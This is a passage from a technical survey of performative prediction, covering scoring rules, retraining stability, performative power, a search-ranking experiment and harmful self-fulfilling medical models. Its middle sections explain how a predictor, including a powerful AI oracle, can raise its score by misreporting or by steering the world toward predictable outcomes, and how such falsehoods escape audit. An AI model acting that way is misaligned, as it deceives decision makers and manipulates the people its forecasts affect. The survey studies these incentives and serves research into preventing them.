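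The other simulation had five possible outcomes. The researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions, dropped 52 that took too long to solve, and found the best-scoring forecast for each of the rest. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases and below 0.042 in another quarter. Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances, and this mattered somewhat more than the strength of the reaction.

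In these toy worlds, the forecaster knows f perfectly and maximises its score without mistakes. A real predictor would have to learn how people react to it, and might not optimise well enough to exploit what it learned. Still, the results suggest that errors above five or ten percent can occur without an unusual response function.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found the direction of the error in two simpler models. In the first, the true probability moves towards the forecast, and the best-scoring forecasts are too extreme, meaning too high when above 50% and too low when below it. In the second, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day, and the best-scoring forecasts are too moderate. Correcting for the bias therefore requires knowing which way people react.

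### Scores that punish errors harder

The error depends on the ratio between how much the forecaster gains from steering and how sharply the score punishes a wrong number. Perhaps a better score could make that ratio tiny. For two outcomes, one can. Consider

e^(Kp) × (x − p + 1/K),

where K is a number the designer chooses. This score is strictly proper, and its best forecast is wrong by at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. The designer can therefore make the error as small as desired, provided that there is some known limit on how strongly people react.

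In the bank example, with K = 100, the best forecast is a 91.5% chance of failure, and the true chance is 90.9%. The forecast is no longer falsely certain, but it still causes a run, because this score is higher for accurate forecasts of likely events than for accurate forecasts of unlikely ones. If the question is instead whether the bank will survive, the best forecast under the same score is 90.6% and the true chance of survival is 90.2%, so the wording of the question determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

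The score is also unusable in practice. With K = 100, it penalises an error of a given size more than 10³⁴ times as heavily near 90% as near 10%, so training on it would do almost nothing to make low probabilities accurate. The paper proves that every score with such a guarantee has this defect to some degree, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, even an impractical score can't guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is close to accurate. The proof, in the supplement to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, relies on a kind of misreport that isn't possible with two outcomes. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and the accurate forecasts that earn equal scores form contour lines, as on a map. A forecaster can misreport by moving the forecast along a contour while the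 actual probabilities move across it in response, to where accurate forecasts earn more. A steeper score raises both the penalty for the misreport and the reward for the shift in probabilities, so it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport.

The guaranteed error is small, though. When people react only weakly, it is a little over 1% of the slope. The theorem shows that no score can eliminate the error, but leaves open whether one could keep it acceptably small.

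### Accurate predictions of a more predictable world

Even if someone found a score that kept errors negligible, the forecaster would still gain by making the world easier to predict. This follows from strict propriety.

For a fixed announcement p, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability q, because it is a weighted average of two payoffs. If the score is strictly proper, the accurate announcement has a higher expected score than any other at every q, so the expected score of accurate forecasts is the upper edge of all these lines. The upper edge of a family of straight lines can bend only upwards, and this one can't be straight, because then a single announcement would score as well as the truth at every q and the score would not be strictly proper.

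As a result, under any strictly proper score, an accurate forecast that lies between two other accurate forecasts scores worse than at least one of them. For the bank, 60% scores worse than both 10% and 90% under the quadratic score. Under another strictly proper score, one of those extremes might score higher than the other.

An example from the same supplement shows that a predictor can steer an outcome a long way while making only a small error. Let the true probability of an event be f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts p up to 80%, and 80% for any higher forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, but the best forecast under the quadratic score is 0%, which gives the event a 2.4% chance of happening. An auditor might well be satisfied with an error of 2.4 points, but the forecast has also lowered the event's probability by almost 78 points from the 80% that the accurate forecast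 would have produced.

Auditing is even harder when a forecaster predicts what would happen under each of several actions and a decision maker then chooses one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports the true probabilities, the decision maker picks the first action, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance of success but reports the second accurately, the decision maker picks the second. The expected score rises to about −0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The decision maker never takes the first action, so the data contain no outcomes that could expose the false forecast.

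A general version of this result has also been proved. If an accurate forecast of one situation scores lower than a mildly wrong forecast of another, then for some way of responding to forecasts, the predictor can raise its score by misreporting. This holds even when publishing the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same worry about powerful AI: a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. The mathematics supports this incentive, but the predictable world need not be a bad one. The lender's optimal score of 0% produced fewer defaults, and a bank that is sure to survive would also be highly predictable. But the quadratic score rewards near-certain disaster as much as near-certain safety, and which of them the forecaster can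 bring about depends on how people react.

### Paying for accuracy alone

Chan studies audits that fine a forecaster for misreporting, with an expected fine that grows with the distance between the report and the true probability. Adding these audits to a strictly proper score reduces manipulation, but no finite fine removes it. In the coin example, an audit penalty equal to half the squared misreport lowers the best forecast from 90% to 83.3%, which is still above the accurate 76.7%. Paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of a score removes the manipulation, because misreporting then brings only the risk of a fine. But the auditor has to know the true probability, or at least have a good idea of it, and an auditor who knows it has little need for a forecaster. Chan also points out that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

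For forecasts about actions, Boeken and colleagues describe a score equal to the decision maker's gain plus an accuracy bonus too small to change which action is best. This score aligns the forecaster's incentives with the decision maker's. That seems sensible for a human consultant, but it gives an oracle a goal about the world, which the people who proposed oracles wanted to avoid.

Their other proposal is to stop paying for predictability. The forecaster would answer for the squared error (p − q)² but not for the unpredictability q(1 − q). A single outcome doesn't reveal q. But suppose that n independent outcomes follow the same forecast, with n at least 2, and that the event happens in a fraction m of them. Then

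(p − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

equals the squared error on average. The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in m. Under this score, announcing a certain bank run costs 0.003 on average, while each of the three accurate forecasts costs nothing. More data would make the estimate less noisy, but the incentive is already right with two outcomes.

A newspaper that covers hundreds of similar banks could try this, but the method needs outcomes that don't influence one another, and one bank's failure often causes another. It also wouldn't work for a question about a single election. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead scores several predictors against each other in a zero-sum competition.

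Even with unlimited data, the corrected score gives no reason to announce 10% rather than 90%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that this remaining choice is itself dangerous, since a capable system could learn to use it to bring about worlds it happens to favour, such as more predictable ones. Under retraining, what happens to the bank depends instead on whether the first forecast was above or below 60%.

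## When repeated retraining settles, and on what

Retraining took the lender's model to a score of 20%, and would have done so from any starting score. The newspaper's bank-run forecast could end at 10% or 90%, depending on where it began. Some retraining loops never settle. Whether a loop settles, and whether its starting point matters, depends mostly on how strongly the data react to a change in the model and how much a change in the data then alters the next fit.

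### A condition for settling

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining always converges to a single stable model. It involves three numbers.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. The data distributions that two models produce differ by at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. This difference is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of sand, it would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much sand is carried and how far. For a yes-or-no event, it is the change in probability, so ε is the steepest slope of the response function.

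The smoothness β is an upper bound on how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. Retraining adjusts the parameters to bring this slope to zero. The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. Plotted against the parameters, the loss must bend upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2, so it has one lowest point and no flat stretches.

If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. From a starting distance D, retraining gets within δ of the stable model after at most about log(D/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds. Mathematicians call this exponential convergence a linear rate.

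Under the quadratic loss for a single event, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals the steepest slope of f. The lender's slope is 0.6. Its scores start 10 points from the stable 20%, and are 6, 3.6 and 2.2 points away after the next three retrainings. The bank-run curve has a slope of 1.225 at 60%, so the theorem's guarantee of a single stable forecast doesn't apply to it, and the curve has three.

Whether retraining settles depends on the size of the slope, not its sign. The traffic forecast has a slope of −0.6, and retraining it repeatedly from 80% gives 32%, 60.8%, 43.5% and 53.9%. The forecast overshoots 50% each time but still gets closer to it.

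### Why the gap shrinks

The proof of the theorem compares two models, θ and θ′. Deploying each model and refitting it on the resulting data gives G(θ) and G(θ′). The average loss on the data from θ′ has zero slope at G(θ′), because G(θ′) minimizes that loss.

On the data from θ, the slope at the same point may not be zero, but it can't be large. The two datasets differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, where the double bars denote distance, and each unit of difference changes the slope by at most β. The slope is therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. But a bowl with curvature γ has a slope of at least γd at a distance d from its bottom, and the bottom of this bowl is G(θ). Hence

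γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

Dividing by γ shows that refitting multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. If ρ is below 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem refitting has exactly one fixed point, and repeated refitting converges to it from any starting model.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. The need for strong convexity is surprising. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive, and the best refit is −1. The outcome is then −ε, and the best refit is 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is a millionth. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, with slope y, so even a tiny change in y moves the best fit from one end of the range to the other if it changes the sign of y.

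Neither the squared loss nor the logarithmic loss meets the strong convexity requirement for every data point in models that predict from a weighted sum of features. Developers can make these losses strongly convex by adding a penalty on large parameters. A neural network's loss usually isn't even convex in its parameters. To handle this case, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, measure how the data change with a model's predictions rather than its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as the quadratic loss is. However, their approach requires a stricter limit on how the data change. Deployment may make some kinds of case rarer or more common, but it can't produce new kinds.

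The convergence rate can't be improved without changing the procedure. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs problems in which refitting on the latest data shrinks the distance by a factor of ρ per round and no faster. It also shows, in a setting close to that of Mofakhami and colleagues, that refitting on the last two datasets together can still converge when the ratio corresponding to ρ is as high as 1.15.

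### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of a bank, starting from 18,357 real credit records, 45% of them from people who had defaulted. The bank predicts default from 10 features using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Applicants can change three of the features without affecting whether they default: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. To best balance a lower risk score against the effort of changing, they shift each of these features by −ε times its weight in the model.

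Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. But the theorem covered only one of the tested values, ε = 0.01. The penalty gave a γ of 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee stopped at an ε of about 0.027 or lower. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) found in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* that retraining still settled at ε = 25 in a later version of the simulation, in which some applicants react late.

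So a ρ above 1 doesn't mean that retraining will fail. The theorem has to hold for the most awkward reaction that its three numbers allow, and these applicants are much more cooperative than that. (They are also invented. The credit records are real, but nobody measured how actual borrowers respond.)

### Small steps on fresh data

Developers often adjust a model gradually instead of refitting it from scratch. They measure the slope of the loss on the latest data, treating those data as fixed, and change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This step leaves out the steering term, so it moves towards stable models rather than optimal ones.

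*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that this method has the same threshold as full refitting. With suitably small steps, it converges if ρ is below 1 and can fail otherwise. The paper also studies a version that takes one step after each new data point and then redeploys. After k deployments, the average squared distance to the stable model is proportional to 1/k, as it would be if the data didn't react. The reaction only increases the constant, because γ − εβ replaces γ. In the paper's experiments, redeploying after every step generally worked better than taking many steps between deployments when reactions were weak, and worse when they were strong.

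The shared threshold is again a worst-case condition. Suppose people react against a forecast so strongly that f(p) = 1 − p. Refitting from 20% then makes the forecast alternate between 80% and 20% forever. Moving a quarter of the way towards the observed frequency each time instead gives 20%, 35%, 42.5% and 46.3%, converging to 50%. Small steps don't help if the reaction reinforces the forecast. A bank-run forecast just above 60% still drifts up to 90%, but more slowly.

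### When there is nothing to settle on

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which no stable model exists. The model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 if θ is above 1/2. A model that predicts 0 produces the outcome 1, so the retrained model predicts 1. That produces the outcome 0, so the next model predicts 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and every prediction has the largest possible error.

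The epidemic forecast that triggers social distancing above 50% works this way. Many real systems may too, because people often act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for being predicted to need help. No finite ε can bound such a jump, because an arbitrarily small change in the model can cause a large change in the data.

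### Stable models that are hard to find

If the reaction is continuous and the parameters are bounded, a stable model exists for any convex loss, even when ρ is far above 1. Repeated retraining may still fail to find it.

A self-consistent forecast is easy to find for a single probability. The forecaster publishes 50% and sees whether the event happens more or less often than that. If it happens more often, there is a self-consistent forecast somewhere above 50%, so the forecaster tries 75% and keeps halving the range. With many parameters, there are too many directions to search.

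*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, for reasons like those behind Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the existence proof gives no quick way to find it. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast general method for it would also solve all the others quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game is also PPAD-complete, and computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists for either problem.

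The proof hides a hard problem inside the world's reaction. Suppose that deploying parameters x produces the outcome g(x) and that the loss is half the squared distance between the two. Refitting then returns g(x), so a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

This g has the same fixed points as T. If λ is small, the outcome mostly copies the model, and ρ is barely above 1. A smaller λ also requires finding the stable model more precisely, so the hardness depends on both ρ and the required accuracy. The problem remains hard even when the outcome is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant.

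Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture about fast methods. If a developer can learn about the world only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining would produce, the number of deployments needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Real borrowers' behaviour presumably doesn't encode hard mathematical problems. Still, these results rule out a general method, so finding a single stable model when predictions strongly influence people requires some helpful knowledge of how those people react.

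### Forcing the loop to settle

A developer could try to bring ρ below 1 by raising γ with a larger penalty on large parameters or predictions. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful stable points. Hardt is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), and a simple version of his main example shows the result of adding the penalty.

A video site predicts how long people will watch each video, and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose the actual average watch time is q + 2p hours, where p is the current prediction and q is the part due to the video's quality. If q = 1 and the first prediction is 1 hour, repeated retraining gives predictions of 3, 7 and 15 hours, and they keep growing without limit. If the site adds a penalty of four times the square of the new prediction to the squared error, the best new prediction is (q + 2p)/5.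 The predictions then go from 1 hour to 0.6, 0.44 and 0.38, and converge to a third of an hour.

Hardt proves that in models like this, a big enough penalty always makes retraining converge to a multiple of the quality signal, however strong the site's own influence. The site therefore ends up ranking its videos by quality, which may be all it wants. But the predictions themselves are badly wrong. At a prediction of 20 minutes, people watch for 1 hour and 40 minutes. The penalised loss isn't strictly proper, so the model that retraining returns unchanged is no longer an accurate one. (The only accurate prediction in this example is −1 hour, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. It would also rank the best videos last.)

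Another result from Hardt is useful even when retraining settles by itself. If the response is a straight line and doesn't change over time, three successive models are enough to calculate the stable score. The lender's scores were 10%, 14% and 16.4%, so they rose by 4 points and then by 2.4, which is 0.6 times as much. Each later change is also 0.6 times the one before, so the changes form a geometric series and the scores settle at 10 + 4/(1 − 0.6) = 20%. The ratio is also the strength of the model's influence, which no audit of the final model's records could show. The calculation no longer works if conditions change for other reasons between retrainings.

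### Random mixtures of models

A single stable model may not exist, or may be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by having the developer keep a list of models and pick one at random for each deployment. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

The list comes from a no-regret algorithm, a concept from online learning. In each round, the algorithm picks a model and then incurs a loss on whatever data arrive. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight on the same data. The algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero for every sequence of losses the problem allows. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is no-regret for convex losses with bounded slopes. So is refitting on all the data collected so far, if the loss is also strongly convex.

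Farina and Perdomo prove that if any such algorithm runs for T rounds, choosing uniformly at random among its T models gives a mixture that is stable to within the regret divided by T. This holds for any distribution map. With a strongly convex loss, the shortfall from stability shrinks roughly like (log T)/T.

The reaction doesn't matter because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model and then picks the data to hurt it, and borrowers or drivers can't do worse than that. Regret also compares models on the data that actually arrived, just as stability does. The only remaining difference is that the algorithm receives samples instead of whole distributions, but each sample is drawn fresh from the distribution of the model then in use, so the sampling errors cancel on average.

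In the alternating example, refitting on all past outcomes means predicting their average. If the first prediction is 1/2, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 |

The predictions approach 1/2, but the outcomes keep alternating. Over a long run, half of the outcomes are 1, so no fixed prediction would do better than 1/2, and the mixture is stable.

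That is a weak kind of success. In the epidemic version, each forecast determines whether there is a wave, yet the later forecasts all put the probability of one close to 50%. Strictly proper scores make a single stable forecast self-consistent, but a stable mixture only has to be right on average across its deployments. A school district with thousands of students might accept that, but it is useless to someone who asks an oracle about one epidemic.

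### How good a stable model is

When a model's influence on the data is weak, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Suppose an optimal model is a distance d from a stable one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's, because the loss curves upwards from its minimum. The optimal model can make up for this only by shifting the data, which it can do by at most εd, and that lowers its loss by at most Lεd. This reduction must be at least as large as the extra loss, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ. For the biased coin with ε = 0.25, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 25 percentage points. The actual distance was 13.3 points.

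With stronger influence, the bound can be too large to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. In a simple version, the outcome is z = 0.75θ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Refitting multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to zero. But the loss after deployment is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Starting from θ = 1, two refits raise it from −0.25 to −0.14 and then −0.08. Each refit minimizes the loss on the latest data but increases the loss after deployment. In the paper's construction, this happens whenever ρ is between 1/2 and 1, where the convergence theorem still applies.

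The same thing can happen with an ordinary forecast and the quadratic loss, which looks less contrived than the loss above, which directly rewards large outcomes that match the sign of θ. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability f(p) = 0.5 + 0.75(p − 0.5) when the forecast probability of heads is p. The only stable forecast is 50%, and retraining converges to it from any starting forecast. Its expected loss is 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected loss. For example, a forecast of 100% makes heads 87.5% likely and has an expected loss of 0.125.

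Yet 50% is also the only accurate forecast. Its loss is high only because the coin is hard to predict when nobody pushes it towards heads or tails.

The gap remains under a stricter test of accuracy called multicalibration, which requires, roughly, that a predictor's forecasts match the observed frequencies within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a predictor can pass this test on the data it produces, for every group one could define by features and forecast, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

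### Worlds that remember earlier models

The distribution map makes the data depend only on the current model, but borrowers may still be paying off loans priced by an earlier one. Brown and colleagues let the next distribution depend on both the new model and the previous distribution. The data can then keep changing even when the same model is redeployed, so stability requires both a model and a distribution. The distribution must stay the same while the model is in use, and the model must be the best fit for that distribution.

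Memory makes it harder for retraining to settle. Let ε limit how strongly the distribution reacts to changes in both the model and the previous distribution. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable pair of model and distribution if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. With the squared loss, this condition becomes ε < 1/2, compared with ε < 1 without memory.

They show with a small example that the stricter limit is necessary. The next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome and θ is the prediction. Retraining sets each prediction to the last outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εθ. If ε = 0.4, predictions that start at 1 rise to 1.8, then 2.44, and converge to 5. If ε = 0.6, they rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and grow without bound. Without the memory term εd, they would converge to 2.5 at ε = 0.6.

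Some kinds of memory interfere less with convergence. If the population consists of several groups, each reacting to an older model than the group before it, retraining still converges under the original condition, ρ below 1. The delay still affects the people in the groups. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants who started out identical. Over the first 10 rounds, the group that reacted first got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the group that reacted last, although this difference disappeared as the model settled. Waiting for all three groups to catch up before each retraining only reduced the difference to 2.09%.

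Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check how sensitive its population is, or whether the population follows any fixed rule. Farina and Perdomo avoid the need for such checks by allowing the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models. They show that a no-regret algorithm still produces a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have done better on average over the data that appeared. But this comparison takes those data as given, so a music service could gradually narrow what its listeners enjoy, and its models would still form a stable sequence as long as they predicted the narrower tastes well.

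## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

The music service can narrow its listeners' tastes even if no round of training rewarded a model for doing so. Influence is the change a prediction makes to outcomes, compared with publishing no prediction. It doesn't depend on the reason for the prediction, whereas a control incentive depends on what the predictor would gain by changing an outcome.

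The lender's retraining raised the default rate from 10% to 20% without a control incentive. Its influence is therefore ten percentage points, which accounts for half of the defaults.

The response function f can't supply this comparison alone, because silence isn't one of the forecasts it covers. A bank that tells its staff "0% risk" will cut a borrower's interest rate, whereas a bank that says nothing will charge the usual one. Measuring influence therefore takes one more number, the probability b of the event when nobody publishes a forecast. (Heitzig writes it as f(∅), the reaction to an empty answer.)

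### A small push, repeated

Suppose f(p) = a + 0.9p, where a covers everything else that affects the event. A self-consistent forecast satisfies p = a + 0.9p, so

p = a/(1 − 0.9) = 10a.

Raising a by one percentage point, from 0.05 to 0.06, raises the stable forecast by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

The other nine points come from repeated publication. When a rises, the forecast is still 50%, and the event happens 51% of the time. The retrained model predicts 51%, and publishing that forecast raises the frequency by another 0.9 of a point, to 51.9%. Each further addition is 0.9 times the last, so the total rise is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The forecast rises slowly, reaching 56.5% after ten retrainings and about 59% after 22. It is never more than one point away from the frequency that follows it, so a routine accuracy check would probably pass every model in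 the series.

For a straight-line response with slope s, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s). A slope of 0.6 multiplies a push by 2.5, and a slope of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. If people react against the forecast, as drivers do, the multiplier is below 1, so the loop dampens the push. The traffic forecast's slope of −0.6 gives a multiplier of 0.625.

The push can also be a mistake in the records. Let a be 0.05 again, but suppose clerks overstate the event's frequency by one point. Retraining now settles at 60%, where p = f(p) + 0.01, and the event happens 59% of the time. The clerks' mistake has raised the true frequency by nine points, from 50%, but an auditor with perfect records would find an error of only one point.

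The same sum limits how much influence a stable forecast can have. If the first announcement is b, the frequency before there were any forecasts, and the slope of f never exceeds some L below 1 in absolute value, then the stable forecast is at most |f(b) − b|/(1 − L) away from b. For the lender, announcing the old default rate of 10% raised defaults to 14%, and L is 0.6, so the limit is 4/0.4 = 10 points. The lender's influence equals this limit, with four points coming from the first announcement and six from retraining.

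### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of influence for platforms with millions of users, which have no single response function that an outsider could plot. An investigator chooses which users and which of their data to consider, how to measure the distance between two possible versions of a user's data, and which actions the firm could take, such as deploying a different model. For each action, the investigator takes the expected distance between each user's current data and the data that user would have produced under that action, then averages over users. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

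Suppose a firm forecasts a 50% chance of an event for everyone in a large group, and the event's frequency under a forecast p is f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. Switching the forecast to 100% would raise the frequency from 50% to 95%. The outcome would change for at least 45 people in every 100, so the firm's power over it is at least 0.45. This measure compares the switch with the firm's current conduct rather than with making no forecast. That suits a regulator who wants to know what a change of algorithm did, but it can miss influence that every available action shares.

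The definition does not depend on the firm's objective, so, as Hardt and colleagues point out, an investigator doesn't need to know what that objective is or whether the firm achieves it. The measure therefore applies equally to a predictor that has no incentive to steer.

A firm with little performative power can't gain much from steering. If the firm's power is P, every model it could deploy produces data within a distance P of the current data, so any two of these models produce data at most 2P apart. Let L here be the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Swapping one model's data for the other's then changes the loss of any given model by at most 2LP. Hardt and colleagues apply this bound twice, once to a model fitted to past data and once to the optimal model, to show that the fitted model's loss in actual use is at most 4LP above the optimum. A small gain from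 steering doesn't imply low power, however, since a firm with a lot of power may have nothing to gain from using it.

Competition can remove most of the incentive to steer while leaving the forecasters' combined influence intact. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Morgenstern already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. In the biased-coin example, f(p) = 0.575 + 0.25p. Suppose n forecasters share the coin, each flip responds to one of them picked at random, and each forecaster's score covers all the flips. Each announcement then has 1/n of the effect it would have alone, so the steering term in the derivative of the forecaster's expected score is also divided by n. A lone forecaster does best by announcing 90%. With two forecasters, each responding as well as possible to the other, both announce 82%. With ten, all announce 77.6%, close to the stable forecast of 76.7%.

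Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the number of competing firms grows, their equilibrium approaches a stable point of the market that a single firm would face. Yet ten forecasters who all announce the same number affect the coin exactly as much as one forecaster would. None of them can gain much by steering it, and together they still move it. (If they colluded, they would regain the monopolist's incentive as well.)

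In another of the paper's models, applicants change their features to win a firm's approval. The firm's power has an upper limit, set by what applicants would lose by going elsewhere, and is greatest when the firm can tailor its decisions to each person.

### Swapping search results

An experiment on web search, which grew out of an antitrust case, has measured this kind of influence on real people. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival shopping-comparison sites down its search results while displaying its own prominently, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Much of the argument was about how strongly a result's position affects how many people click on it.

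Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and revealed the page again, usually within about 40 milliseconds. The possible arrangements were the original page and versions with two results swapped, or with advertisements or shopping boxes removed. The extension never added anything to the page. Over five months from September 2023, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Because the arrangement was random, differences in clicks between arrangements measure the effect of position, not the quality of the results.

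Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. Moving it down to third place reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half of its clicks. Combining several changes had a larger effect. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when it dropped one place and the page showed the box and advertisements than when it stayed first on a page with neither. These figures are lower bounds on Google's performative power, since Google could rearrange its pages more drastically than the researchers did.

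In every order tested, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings were close to performatively stable, at least for a search engine that shows everyone the same order. If such an engine ranked results by last month's clicks, it would tend to keep the order it started with, and each month's clicks would seem to confirm that order.

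Quality still mattered, since the result that Google had ranked first received more clicks in first place than the others did when the extension put them there. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for British users when a result dropped two places. A click is also a small thing to influence, and the experiment didn't measure what people went on to buy or believe.

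### Accurate models and worse outcomes

The same loop can occur in medicine when predictions guide treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer patients because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it and they would have benefited most.

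Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. A useless model has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The table below works through the example with invented numbers for a hospital where half the patients have each type of tumour.

| | Before the model | Model in use | After retraining |
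|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Deploying the model halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, which widens the gap in survival between them and other patients. The model's AUC rises because it now separates survivors from non-survivors better.

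A higher AUC can also mean that patients benefited. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and then began treating patients with a good prognosis, those patients would live longer, and the AUC would rise for the same reason. The AUC can also fall because a model is helping patients. If doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients and it helps, those patients become harder to tell apart from low-risk patients. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, one can tell benefit from harm by knowing the change in AUC, whom the hospital treated before, and whether the predicted event is a good one.

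Checking calibration would catch the problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in their setting can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. But routine retraining removes this mismatch. The refitted model predicts 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they still don't get radiotherapy, and 20% of them survive. This model is stable and perfectly calibrated. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because its "before" data come from a hospital that had already stopped treating these patients.

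*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%, so such patients go without it and die. The model retrained on the next five years of records predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the records won't show it for this group, because nobody in it receives the treatment.

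*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome to match the prediction, from "operative" ones, which only change how the outcome comes about. If a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prophecy is operative and has no influence on survival. But the hospital's records look the same for both kinds of prophecy, with a prediction of death followed by a death.

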